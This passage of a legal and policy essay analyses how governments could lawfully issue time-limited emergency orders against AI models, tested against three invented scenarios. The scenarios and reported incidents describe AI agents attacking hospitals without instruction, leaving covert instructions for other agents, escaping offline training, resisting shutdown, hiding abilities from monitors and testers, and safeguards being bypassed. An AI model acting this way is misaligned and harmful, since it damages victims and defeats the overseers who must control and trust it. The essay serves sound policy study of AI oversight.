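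Broad phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" avoid false precision and can cover disasters that nobody has imagined. But they leave officials unsure of their powers, and after *Loper Bright*, the government might not learn what such words mean until after it has issued an order.

The ballot proposal combines the two methods. It starts with numbers, then requires the commission to replace them with "objective indicators" based on expert advice and review these every year. Anthropic's draft is much more rigid. Hashim points out that the draft would never let Commerce set its own standard for a safe model, so only Congress could correct a mistake.

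Flexibility is also risky because the commission could widen its definition of catastrophic harm in an emergency and then issue an order under the new definition. The proposal partly guards against this by inviting public comment within 30 days and making emergency changes lapse after 180 days unless the commission confirms them through its normal procedure. It could also require prompt court review of any order that relied on an emergency change. The commission could then respond to a new danger, but it would not be the sole judge of its own powers.

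## Writing an emergency order that limits itself

American history gives companies and the public good reason to doubt that an emergency order will end when the danger does. The status notes in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* indicate that at least 45 national emergencies were in force on 24 June 2026. Twenty-four of them were more than ten years old, and the oldest dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of November 1979. In August President Trump declared another, over the electricity grid, in the White House order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). He had declared one on the same subject in 2020, and nobody appears to have formally ended it.

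Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because a Senate committee was alarmed in 1973 to find four emergencies in force. By 2022 there were 40, according to the Cato Institute. The original Act let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed a resolution to end one, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but they lacked the two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

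Presidents can also renew an emergency with very little explanation. In September 2026 Trump renewed the one declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because "the terrorist threat continues", Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. New declarations have become more frequent. Presidents averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review. Nixon (2025), in *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, counted six in the first ten weeks of 2025.

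Emergency rule affects daily life less than one might guess from these numbers. The Cato Institute estimates that more than 90% of modern declarations have relied on IEEPA, which presidents have mostly used to sanction foreigners. Still, the count shows that presidents rarely give up a power they can easily renew.

That habit adds weight to Frazier's warning that fear of AI could make emergency rule normal before any emergency occurs. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and demanded a pause on advanced systems, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026). A senator's speech has no legal effect, but a president could use the same words to declare an emergency. An AI emergency might also be unusually hard to end because, while a flood recedes, developers release a more capable model every few months,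 and each release could justify another renewal.

### "Emergency Powers for Good"

Berkeley law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue in "Emergency Powers for Good" that lasting reforms made under emergency powers can sometimes be legitimate. Courts usually ask whether an emergency measure is necessary and proportionate to restoring normal life. A measure meant to change society permanently cannot pass that test, because it does not aim to restore normal life. For such measures, Chachko and Linos would keep time limits but replace the usual test with a requirement of broad agreement across parties and institutions, and a strict check that the measure does not fall hardest on vulnerable groups.

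*Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* answers critics by pointing out how few measures pass its test. Of its three American examples, only President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt both fail.

Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that frightened people agree to things they would normally reject, and that opponents keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. They also dispute that the car rescue had broad consensus. The Senate had voted down a bailout, and Bush used money that Congress had set aside for financial institutions. His supporters were mostly leading Democrats, and many Republicans objected. If that counts as broad consensus, they argue, judges can use the test to reach whatever result they prefer. In their view, the Constitution already provides a way to measure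 consensus, which is passing a law.

The critics are right about legal authority. The tariff and eviction cases were decided on what Congress had authorised, and a letter of support from both parties' leaders would not have changed the statutes. Chachko and Linos have a better point about politics, since an order that only one party supports will look like a pretext to the other. Their argument matters little for withdrawing a single model for a month, because that measure is temporary and has to be proportionate anyway. It would matter more for an indefinite freeze on AI development, which would need a law.

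### What to put in the order

An official cannot repair the National Emergencies Act, but can write an order that avoids its faults.

| Part | What to write | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Evidence for each condition in the statute, in the statute's own words, dated before the decision | A justification invented afterwards |
| Mechanism | How the harm would happen, step by step | Action on a general fear |
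| Milder measures | Each realistic alternative and why it would fail | A shutdown where a repair would do |
| Scope | The model, version, capability and users covered | Harm to people and products that pose no danger |
| Expiry | A fixed date | A restriction that lasts because nobody acts |
| Condition for lifting | A test that the developer can pass | Use of the order as leverage in another dispute |
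| Renewal | New evidence and the legislature's approval | Officials extending their own power |
| Publication | The order, its legal basis and everything that would not help an attacker | Rumour, favouritism and pretext |

Suppose government testers find that a model can write working attacks on the software that runs water-treatment plants. It would be better for officials to state that testers got past the safeguards in 40 of 50 attempts, that the attacks worked in six of ten simulations, that 900 plants use the software, and that its manufacturer needs three weeks to repair it than to state only that the model "poses an unacceptable risk," which a judge could not check. Officials would also acknowledge that nobody has seen a criminal try this and explain why they expect one to, so that readers could distinguish what testers observed from what officials inferred.

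The three weeks give the order a natural expiry date. They also raise the question of whether officials could protect the plants instead of restricting the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should usually prefer such "resilience", because rivals will match a dangerous capability within months. They identify three features that make an intervention extraordinary and therefore harder to justify:

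- It restricts an activity because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government.

An order withdrawing a model because strangers might misuse it has all three. An order against a developer whose own agents have broken into another company's computers is easier to defend, because the harm has already happened and the developer's conduct contributed to it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. In the example, officials could use the three weeks to repair the plants' software, after which they would not need the restriction.

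They also want anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say where those measures would stop. In an order, that means naming what remains allowed. If officials only need to block attacks on industrial software, the order should not restrict the model's other uses. Officials should ask the developer beforehand whether it can apply so narrow a restriction, since Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in June.

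The condition for lifting the order needs the same precision. The developer's engineers would know what to do if the order ended "when testers fail to get past the repaired safeguards in 200 attempts using these methods," but they would have to guess if it ended "when the Secretary is satisfied that the model is safe." The test must be achievable, or a temporary order becomes a ban. Officials should also keep some test questions secret so that the developer cannot simply train the model to pass.

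Renewal is the hardest part to write, because an official cannot require Congress to vote. The order can still state that it will lapse on a set date unless Congress extends it. Several reform bills would make this the general rule. One of them, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill cleared committees in both houses in December 2024 with only one vote against but then stalled, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. States have gone further, with Schwab (2026) counting sixteen that have shifted emergency powers from governors to legislatures. They include Kentucky, where a governor's disaster orders expire after 30 days unless legislators extend them.

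A legislature that is deadlocked or in recess might let a necessary order lapse. A short extension by a judge would cover that gap. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that reform needs both new legislation and courts that do not defer, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

Commerce published neither its June order nor its evidence, which made every other question harder to settle. Officials can withhold the working details of an attack and still publish its success rates, their reasoning and the alternatives they considered. They can also promise to release the rest once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

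### When the hearing comes afterwards

As Goitein points out, the emergency powers that Congress grants do not override constitutional rights. The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the federal government deprives anyone of property, which normally means notice and a hearing. But the Supreme Court lets officials act first when delay would be dangerous. In 1908 it allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards.

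*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is the most useful precedent for an AI order. A 1977 statute required the government to stop work at a surface coal mine immediately if an inspection revealed an imminent danger to the public or significant, imminent environmental harm. Mining companies argued that they were entitled to a hearing first. A trial judge agreed and also thought the statute's criteria were too subjective.

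The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that protecting the public justified immediate action and that the statute gave inspectors a fairly objective test. Under one part of that test, inspectors considered whether a rational person would accept exposure to the danger for as long as the repair would take. The government also had to rule on a company's request for temporary relief within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. The challengers showed that inspectors had made mistakes, but the Court replied that any system of regulation produces some errors.

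The hearing must come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, but held that the suspension violated due process because he could have served all of it before anyone ruled on it. A developer facing an 18-day order like the one in June could make the same complaint.

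Delay did serious harm to Garad Jama, an American citizen who ran a money-transfer business in Minneapolis. In November 2001 the Treasury Department froze his accounts under IEEPA, and he could not pay rent or buy groceries. He sued, and about nine months after the freeze officials removed him from their list for lack of evidence. A developer would survive a mistaken order more easily than Jama did, but a small company that had built its product on the developer's model might not survive one.

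An official drafting an AI order should therefore name a hearing officer, offer a hearing within about five days and explain how to request one. This requires little extra work if the government has already written proper findings. If it hasn't, the hearing may reveal that before the restriction does much damage.

### Secret evidence

Officials may learn of a danger through spies or intercepted messages, and publishing that evidence could destroy the source. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit worked out a compromise. A company with Chinese owners had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The judges held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it before the president decided, but they did not require the government to disclose classified evidence.

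The compromise fails when all the important evidence is secret. A judge can read it in private, but judges are used to hearing both sides, and nobody is there to point out an innocent explanation. The Cato Institute notes two cases after 2001 in which courts found due process violations because Treasury had shown its targets none of the record. In one, involving an Islamic charity in Oregon, the Ninth Circuit suggested providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance.

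Britain and Canada use "special advocates", security-cleared lawyers who challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who cannot see it. The advocates usually cannot discuss that evidence with the person, so they may not learn of an alibi. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough of the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions. Companies have weaker rights than people in detention, but the reasoning is sound for them too.

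Secrecy should be a smaller problem in most AI cases, because the central evidence will often be tests of the developer's own model, and the developer needs the details to repair it. The government may still have to hide how it learned that foreign hackers were using the model, but it can base the order on the tests, which would also make the order easier to defend. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in 2025, it relied only on the public record, and Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed its refusal to consider evidence that the company could not see.

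### The free-speech claim

A developer could argue that an order against its model violates the First Amendment. Disputes over encryption in the 1990s give this argument some support. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no prompt route to court. The full court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a decision.

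Other courts have since agreed that code can be speech but have allowed more regulation of it. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that people could read the code, but a computer could also run it with hardly any human thought. The government could restrict what the code did, as long as the restriction did not target the ideas in the code or burden much more speech than necessary.

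Model weights fit the government's side of that argument better than source code does, because programmers learn from reading source code but nobody can understand billions of numbers by reading them. The developer could answer that researchers study weights to discover how models work, and that it deliberately shaped what the model says. In the Pentagon case, Judge Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic decides what each version of Claude will and will not do, which a developer could quote as evidence of editorial choice. Users might also claim a right to receive the model's answers. The Supreme Court has not settled any of these questions.

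The outcome would probably depend on the order's purpose. Restricting a model's ability to attack computers targets what the model does, while restricting a model because it gives wrong or unpopular political answers targets ideas, and courts would apply strict scrutiny to the second. The government's position would be weakest if it had acted because the company criticised it, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

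An order that stops publication carries a further risk because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the censor must go to court quickly and prove that the film is unprotected. Officials who want to stop the release of weights should plan to do the same, even if they think weights are not speech. A court may disagree, and a prompt hearing would then give the order its best chance of surviving.

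### The claim for compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts sometimes treat a severe restriction on property as a taking, but the precedents mostly favour the government. In 1942 the government ordered most gold mines to close so that their workers would move to mines producing more useful metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation because the government had never taken over the mines. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a one-month withdrawal of a model is unlikely to qualify.

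A developer would have a stronger claim to compensation if officials seized its weights or made it hand over the model for government use. A ruling on whether the order was legal would not necessarily settle whether the government owed compensation. In 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for the CDC's eviction ban, which the Supreme Court had blocked as probably unlawful. But that claim rested on tenants physically occupying the landlords' buildings, and withdrawing a model involves no such occupation.

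Even if the Constitution does not require compensation, a legislature could offer it. Without it, one company and its customers bear the cost of protecting everyone. Having to pay could also make officials think harder before acting, and a developer that expected compensation might report a dangerous capability sooner. But a company that profits from a risky product should arguably bear the cost when the risk appears, and a large bill could deter officials from acting in a real emergency.

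American pesticide law once required EPA to compensate manufacturers that still held stocks of a pesticide the agency had suspended and cancelled. In 1988 Congress largely ended those payments but kept compensation for farmers and other users. A similar rule for AI could compensate customers who lost access through no fault of their own, and pay a developer only if it had reported the danger promptly and the order later proved unnecessary.

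### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials who choose a threshold during a crisis already know which company it will affect and what result they want. Even if they choose honestly, the company can plausibly say it was singled out. If they choose the threshold a year earlier, they do not know who will cross it, and they have time to consult critics while companies prepare.

American stock exchanges show how this can work. They stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Anyone can check whether the index has crossed a threshold. The rules stopped trading four times in March 2020, without anyone having to judge during the panic whether it was severe enough.

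Danger from AI has no single index like that, but officials could use published tests. For example, they could agree to restrict a model to vetted users if it completes a standard simulated attack on a power grid in at least five of ten attempts and testers can get past its safeguards within a day. These thresholds would also resemble the objective criteria the Supreme Court approved in *Hodel*.

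*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes something similar for China, whose emergency system has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. For the first two, it draws on the safety policies of AI developers, which pair tests for dangerous capabilities with measures planned in advance for each level of danger. But a company can rewrite its own policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient. A government's threshold for acting should be harder to change, especially while a model is close to crossing it.

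A fixed trigger can measure the wrong thing. The World Health Organization's pandemic scale in 2009 depended on how widely a virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. When a new strain of influenza met the criteria, the organisation declared the highest pandemic phase, although most cases were mild, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. An AI trigger based on one test could likewise be met when the danger is small, or miss a danger that the test did not cover. Officials therefore need a power to act outside the agreed triggers, but orders made under that power should require fuller findings and expire sooner.

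They should also rehearse. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged Canadian politicians to build the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict AI before they have the political will to use them. A rehearsal can test whether those means work. Officials could send a developer a mock order on a Saturday night and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority, block one capability and confirm that no copies are still running. Five days later, they could hold a mock hearing in which a security-cleared lawyer argues that the order was a mistake.

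## Three AI scenarios tested against the standards

The three cases below and all their numbers are invented. Each involves an American developer that earned more than $500 million from its AI models last year. In each, officials want to halt a model or a training run for 30 days.

### Case A: agents attack hospitals and companies

- The developer sells access to a model that customers use as an agent, mostly for office work.
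- Over nine days, agents running on the model broke into the systems of 14 organisations, including two hospitals, and locked or deleted files. Nobody had told them to.
- The victims have documented $130 million in losses. Nobody has died, but both hospitals have postponed operations.
- The developer has ended the agents' sessions twice. Each time, agents working for other customers found instructions that the first group had left online, and the attacks resumed.
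- The agents have stolen login details for a payments company. Investigators see a 50% chance that they will do $2 billion of damage there within 30 days.

The government can answer the first three questions about the danger fairly easily, because harm has occurred and is continuing, and only the attack on the payments company is uncertain. The fourth question, whether a milder measure would be enough, is harder because every attack came from agents working unattended with internet access. The developer could turn off that use and still let people use the model to draft letters.

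The case is worse than anything reported in 2026, but parts of it have happened. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a nonpublic Medicare portal run by the Australian government, and took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board.

### Case B: help with a biological weapon

- The developer plans to release a new model in two weeks as an online service, without publishing the weights.
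- Two independent laboratories gave novices harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. In the first trial, 24 of 100 people with the model finished, compared with 6 of 100 who had only the internet. In the second, the figures were 18 of 90 and 5 of 90.
- Both laboratories tested a version without safeguards.
- The developer says its safeguards block 98% of dangerous requests. No outsider has checked.
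- Officials estimate a 1% chance that the release would lead to an attack that kills 10,000 people.

The laboratories have good evidence of a dangerous capability, since novices with the model succeeded almost four times as often as novices without it, but no evidence that anyone will attempt an attack. The officials' 1% estimate is the weakest number in the case, and it is as much a judgement about criminals as about the model.

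The developer's 98% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because a person can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer might ban the account after the first few, so outsiders need to test the whole system.

An attack would probably take months to prepare, and the developer could withdraw an online service in the meantime. Officials could also ask for something milder than a halt, such as releasing the model only to vetted users until the tests are finished.

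### Case C: the next training run

- In three weeks the developer will start a 100-day training run with ten times the computing power of its last one.
- Its existing models have caused no known harm.
- Twenty independent experts estimated the chance that the run will produce a system nobody can control. The median was 2%, the lowest 0.01% and the highest 15%.
- Officials assume that such a system would have a one-in-four chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which makes the chance of disaster 0.5%.
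- The developer will keep the model offline during training and test it every ten days.

The harm would be extreme, but the evidence for it consists of a survey and an assumption, and the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,500. An obvious milder measure would be to let the run begin and stop it if one of the ten-day tests went badly.

### The value of a 30-day halt

A halt that removes only part of a risk has a higher break-even probability. If the halt removes a share s of the risk, the formula becomes C / (L × s).

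| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the halt (C) | $400 million | $300 million | $500 million |
| Feared loss (L) | $2 billion | $100 billion, at $10 million a death | $10 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed (s) | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Break-even probability | 25% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Estimated probability | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected saving | $800 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

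The halt saves more than it costs in all three cases. The ratio is highest in Case C, at five to one, but the evidence there is the weakest.

That result depends heavily on s. A month's delay makes a training run safer only if somebody uses it to find and fix a problem, and the 5% is a guess at how often that would work. If the true figure is 0.5%, the break-even probability rises to 1% and the halt costs twice what it saves.

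Case B also depends on whether the chance of a biological attack is 1% or 0.5%, and nobody can estimate that risk precisely enough to tell which. At 0.5%, the halt saves an expected $250 million, less than its $300 million cost.

In Case A, the calculation favours turning off unattended use but not halting the whole model. Suppose that turning off unattended use would cost $50 million and remove 75% of the risk, saving $750 million. A full halt would then cost another $350 million and save only another $50 million. An official who compared the halt only with doing nothing would miss this, because the halt would save $800 million in total at a cost of $400 million.

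### Results under the five tests

Two of the five tests come from proposals that Congress has not passed. Congress has also not written a safety statute for AI models, so the second row applies the pesticide law's definition of an imminent hazard as if Congress had copied it into one.

| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Fails | Possible, but only for foreign users | Fails |
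| "Imminent hazard" finding | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Passes for a narrow order | Fails | Fails |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Uncertain | Probably fails | Fails |
| Preliminary injunction | Probably passes for the hospitals | Fails | Fails |

Expected loss justifies the halt in both Case B and Case C, but a lawyer could defend it under at most one of the five legal tests in Case B and none in Case C.

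#### Export controls

Commerce can act fastest with an export order. Its letter to a company takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, as Lawfare explains. The letter may not need much justification either. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that, according to Anthropic, the June letter gave no specific national security rationale.

Export law restricts what foreigners can obtain, but in Case A the agents are dangerous whoever the customer is. To use it, Commerce would need evidence that a foreign military intelligence service was directing the agents or was about to get access to the model.

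Case B fits better. Commerce can require a licence for activities it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security. The order would still do nothing about an American novice. The developer could also argue that remote use is not an export, a question Harvard Law Review describes as unsettled. Commerce would have a stronger claim if the developer planned to send the weights abroad, because the recipients would then have the model itself.

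The developer's quickest way to get such an order lifted would be to have outsiders test its safeguards. Tech Policy Press reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick let some partners use Mythos 5 again in June after he "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for them.

In Case C there is no model to export yet. Commerce might try to keep foreign staff off the training run, since the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but that would not make the system easier to control. Evidence that foreign spies planned to steal the model would help Commerce's case, though it would justify better security more than a halt.

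#### An imminent hazard

Under the pesticide definition, officials would have to show a substantial likelihood that serious harm would occur before an ordinary procedure could finish. They can do this in Case A because the attacks are continuing. They would still have to weigh the model's benefits, which is another reason to turn off unattended use first.

In Case B, a 1% chance is hard to call "likely", even when 10,000 deaths are at stake. Evidence about people's intentions could change that conclusion more than another trial with novices would. Suppose the developer's records showed that 100 people were seriously trying to make a weapon with its older models, and outside tests suggested that the new model would give each of them a 1% chance of success within four months. The chance of at least one attack would then be about 63%.

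In Case C, officials would need evidence about this developer's systems, not a survey. They might have an argument if the developer's last three models had resisted shutdown in repeated tests, each more often than the one before, and if its monitors had missed most of the attempts. Even then, they would have to show that the next model would probably do serious harm within months.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

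Case A meets the bill's trigger in two ways. The agents did more than $100 million of damage that nobody intended, and they pursued goals that neither the developer nor its customers had set. The victims' records and the agents' logs should prove both. The bill requires a proportionate order, so a full halt would be open to legal challenge if the Secretary of Homeland Security had not first considered a narrower order.

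Case B fails under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, however good the laboratories' evidence is, because no incident has occurred and the bill excludes structured testing. The bill also lets the Secretary refer a case to the Attorney General when a violation of the bill's own rules is "about to occur", but a developer could obey those rules and still release a dangerous model. The developer could also argue that the bill does not yet cover the new model, because it has not offered the model to anyone or earned money from it. The result would change only if a real incident occurred or the bill had a different trigger.

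Case C fails for the same reason, but the result could change during the run. If the half-trained model hid an ability from a monitoring system, that would be a covered incident, unless it happened in a structured test. The developer would argue that all its work before release is testing.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft covers both kinds of danger in Case A, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. But Case A has not yet met the threshold of $1 billion in damage, and at the current pace it would take another two months to do so. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the incidents reported in the summer of 2026 appears to have caused that much damage.

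Commerce would therefore depend on the estimate that the agents will do $2 billion of damage at the payments company, and a judge would examine that estimate without deference. Records showing that the agents were already inside the company's systems would probably be enough, as would medical evidence that more than 50 patients were likely to suffer serious injury if the hospitals stayed offline.

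In Case B, a biological attack could easily kill more than 50 people, but Commerce would have to show that the risk was imminent. The laboratories also tested a version of the model other than the finished product. One option in Anthropic's June framework would judge a model as deployed, including its safeguards. The draft may not use those words, but a judge would surely ask about the safeguards. If the laboratories repeated their trials on the finished product and novices did nearly as well as before, Commerce would have a much stronger case, but it would still need evidence that someone was likely to attack soon.

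The draft as reported lets the government block a model's release or use, but in Case C the model does not yet exist. The draft would also stop other agencies from suspending a model's development, according to Bot Mutiny. Officials could return to court once the model existed and an evaluator had found that it evaded its controls.

#### A preliminary injunction

Private plaintiffs can sue in Case A because the agents have already injured them, but judges usually refuse an injunction when money can repair the harm later. A company that lost $10 million can recover it in damages, while a patient whose operation a hospital cancelled may never regain their health, so the hospitals are much better plaintiffs. Even with that harm, the hospitals would get an injunction only if they also showed that the developer was probably legally at fault, for example because it kept selling unattended use after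 the second wave of attacks.

In Case B no plaintiff can show that an injury is likely. Evidence that a particular group planned to use the model against a particular city might change that, but the police would be better placed to act on it than a judge in a civil case. In Case C a plaintiff would need the same kind of proof of injury and, however strong the evidence of danger, would also have to identify a law that the training run violates.

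A developer can use the same remedy against the government. In March 2026 Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. If officials halted the training run in Case C based on the survey, the developer would probably seek a preliminary injunction within days.

### The last chance to act

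Officials in Case C have a good answer to the objection that a disaster may be years away. They can argue that only the last chance to prevent it must be imminent. If the run produces a system that nobody can control, nobody will be able to stop it later, so the government has three weeks to act. Mowshowitz similarly objects to comparing AI with ordinary workplace hazards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Officials could also cite Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who, Hashim reports, thinks AI systems might be fully able to improve themselves next year.

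In disputes over self-defence, international lawyers give weight to whether a state is facing its last chance to prevent an attack. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed principles for deciding when a state may use force against an attack that has not yet begun. His list of factors includes whether the state will have other opportunities to act effectively and, separately, how probable the attack is. The last chance to prevent a disaster may be three weeks away whether the disaster's probability is 50% or one in a million. The International Court of Justice accepted in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if it is certain.

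Officials could also use this argument against every training run, because each one is the last chance to prevent the system it will produce. If ten successive runs each carried a separate 2% risk, the chance that at least one would produce an uncontrollable system would be about 18%. That is a strong reason for Congress to pass a law covering every large run, but not for an emergency order that delays one developer by a month.

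Officials would also have to prove that the start of the run is the last chance to intervene. The developer expects later chances to stop because it plans ten rounds of tests and will keep the model offline. The 2026 incidents give officials some reason to doubt this, because OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents offline during training, and one reached the internet within two weeks.

A better order for Case C would let the run begin but require outside testers to approve it every ten days for it to continue. This would cost far less than a halt, and a bad test result would give officials evidence about this particular system while they could still stop it. The order would fail if the model could hide its abilities from the testers or escape between tests. If officials could show that either was likely, they would have a much better argument that their last chance to act is before the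 run starts.
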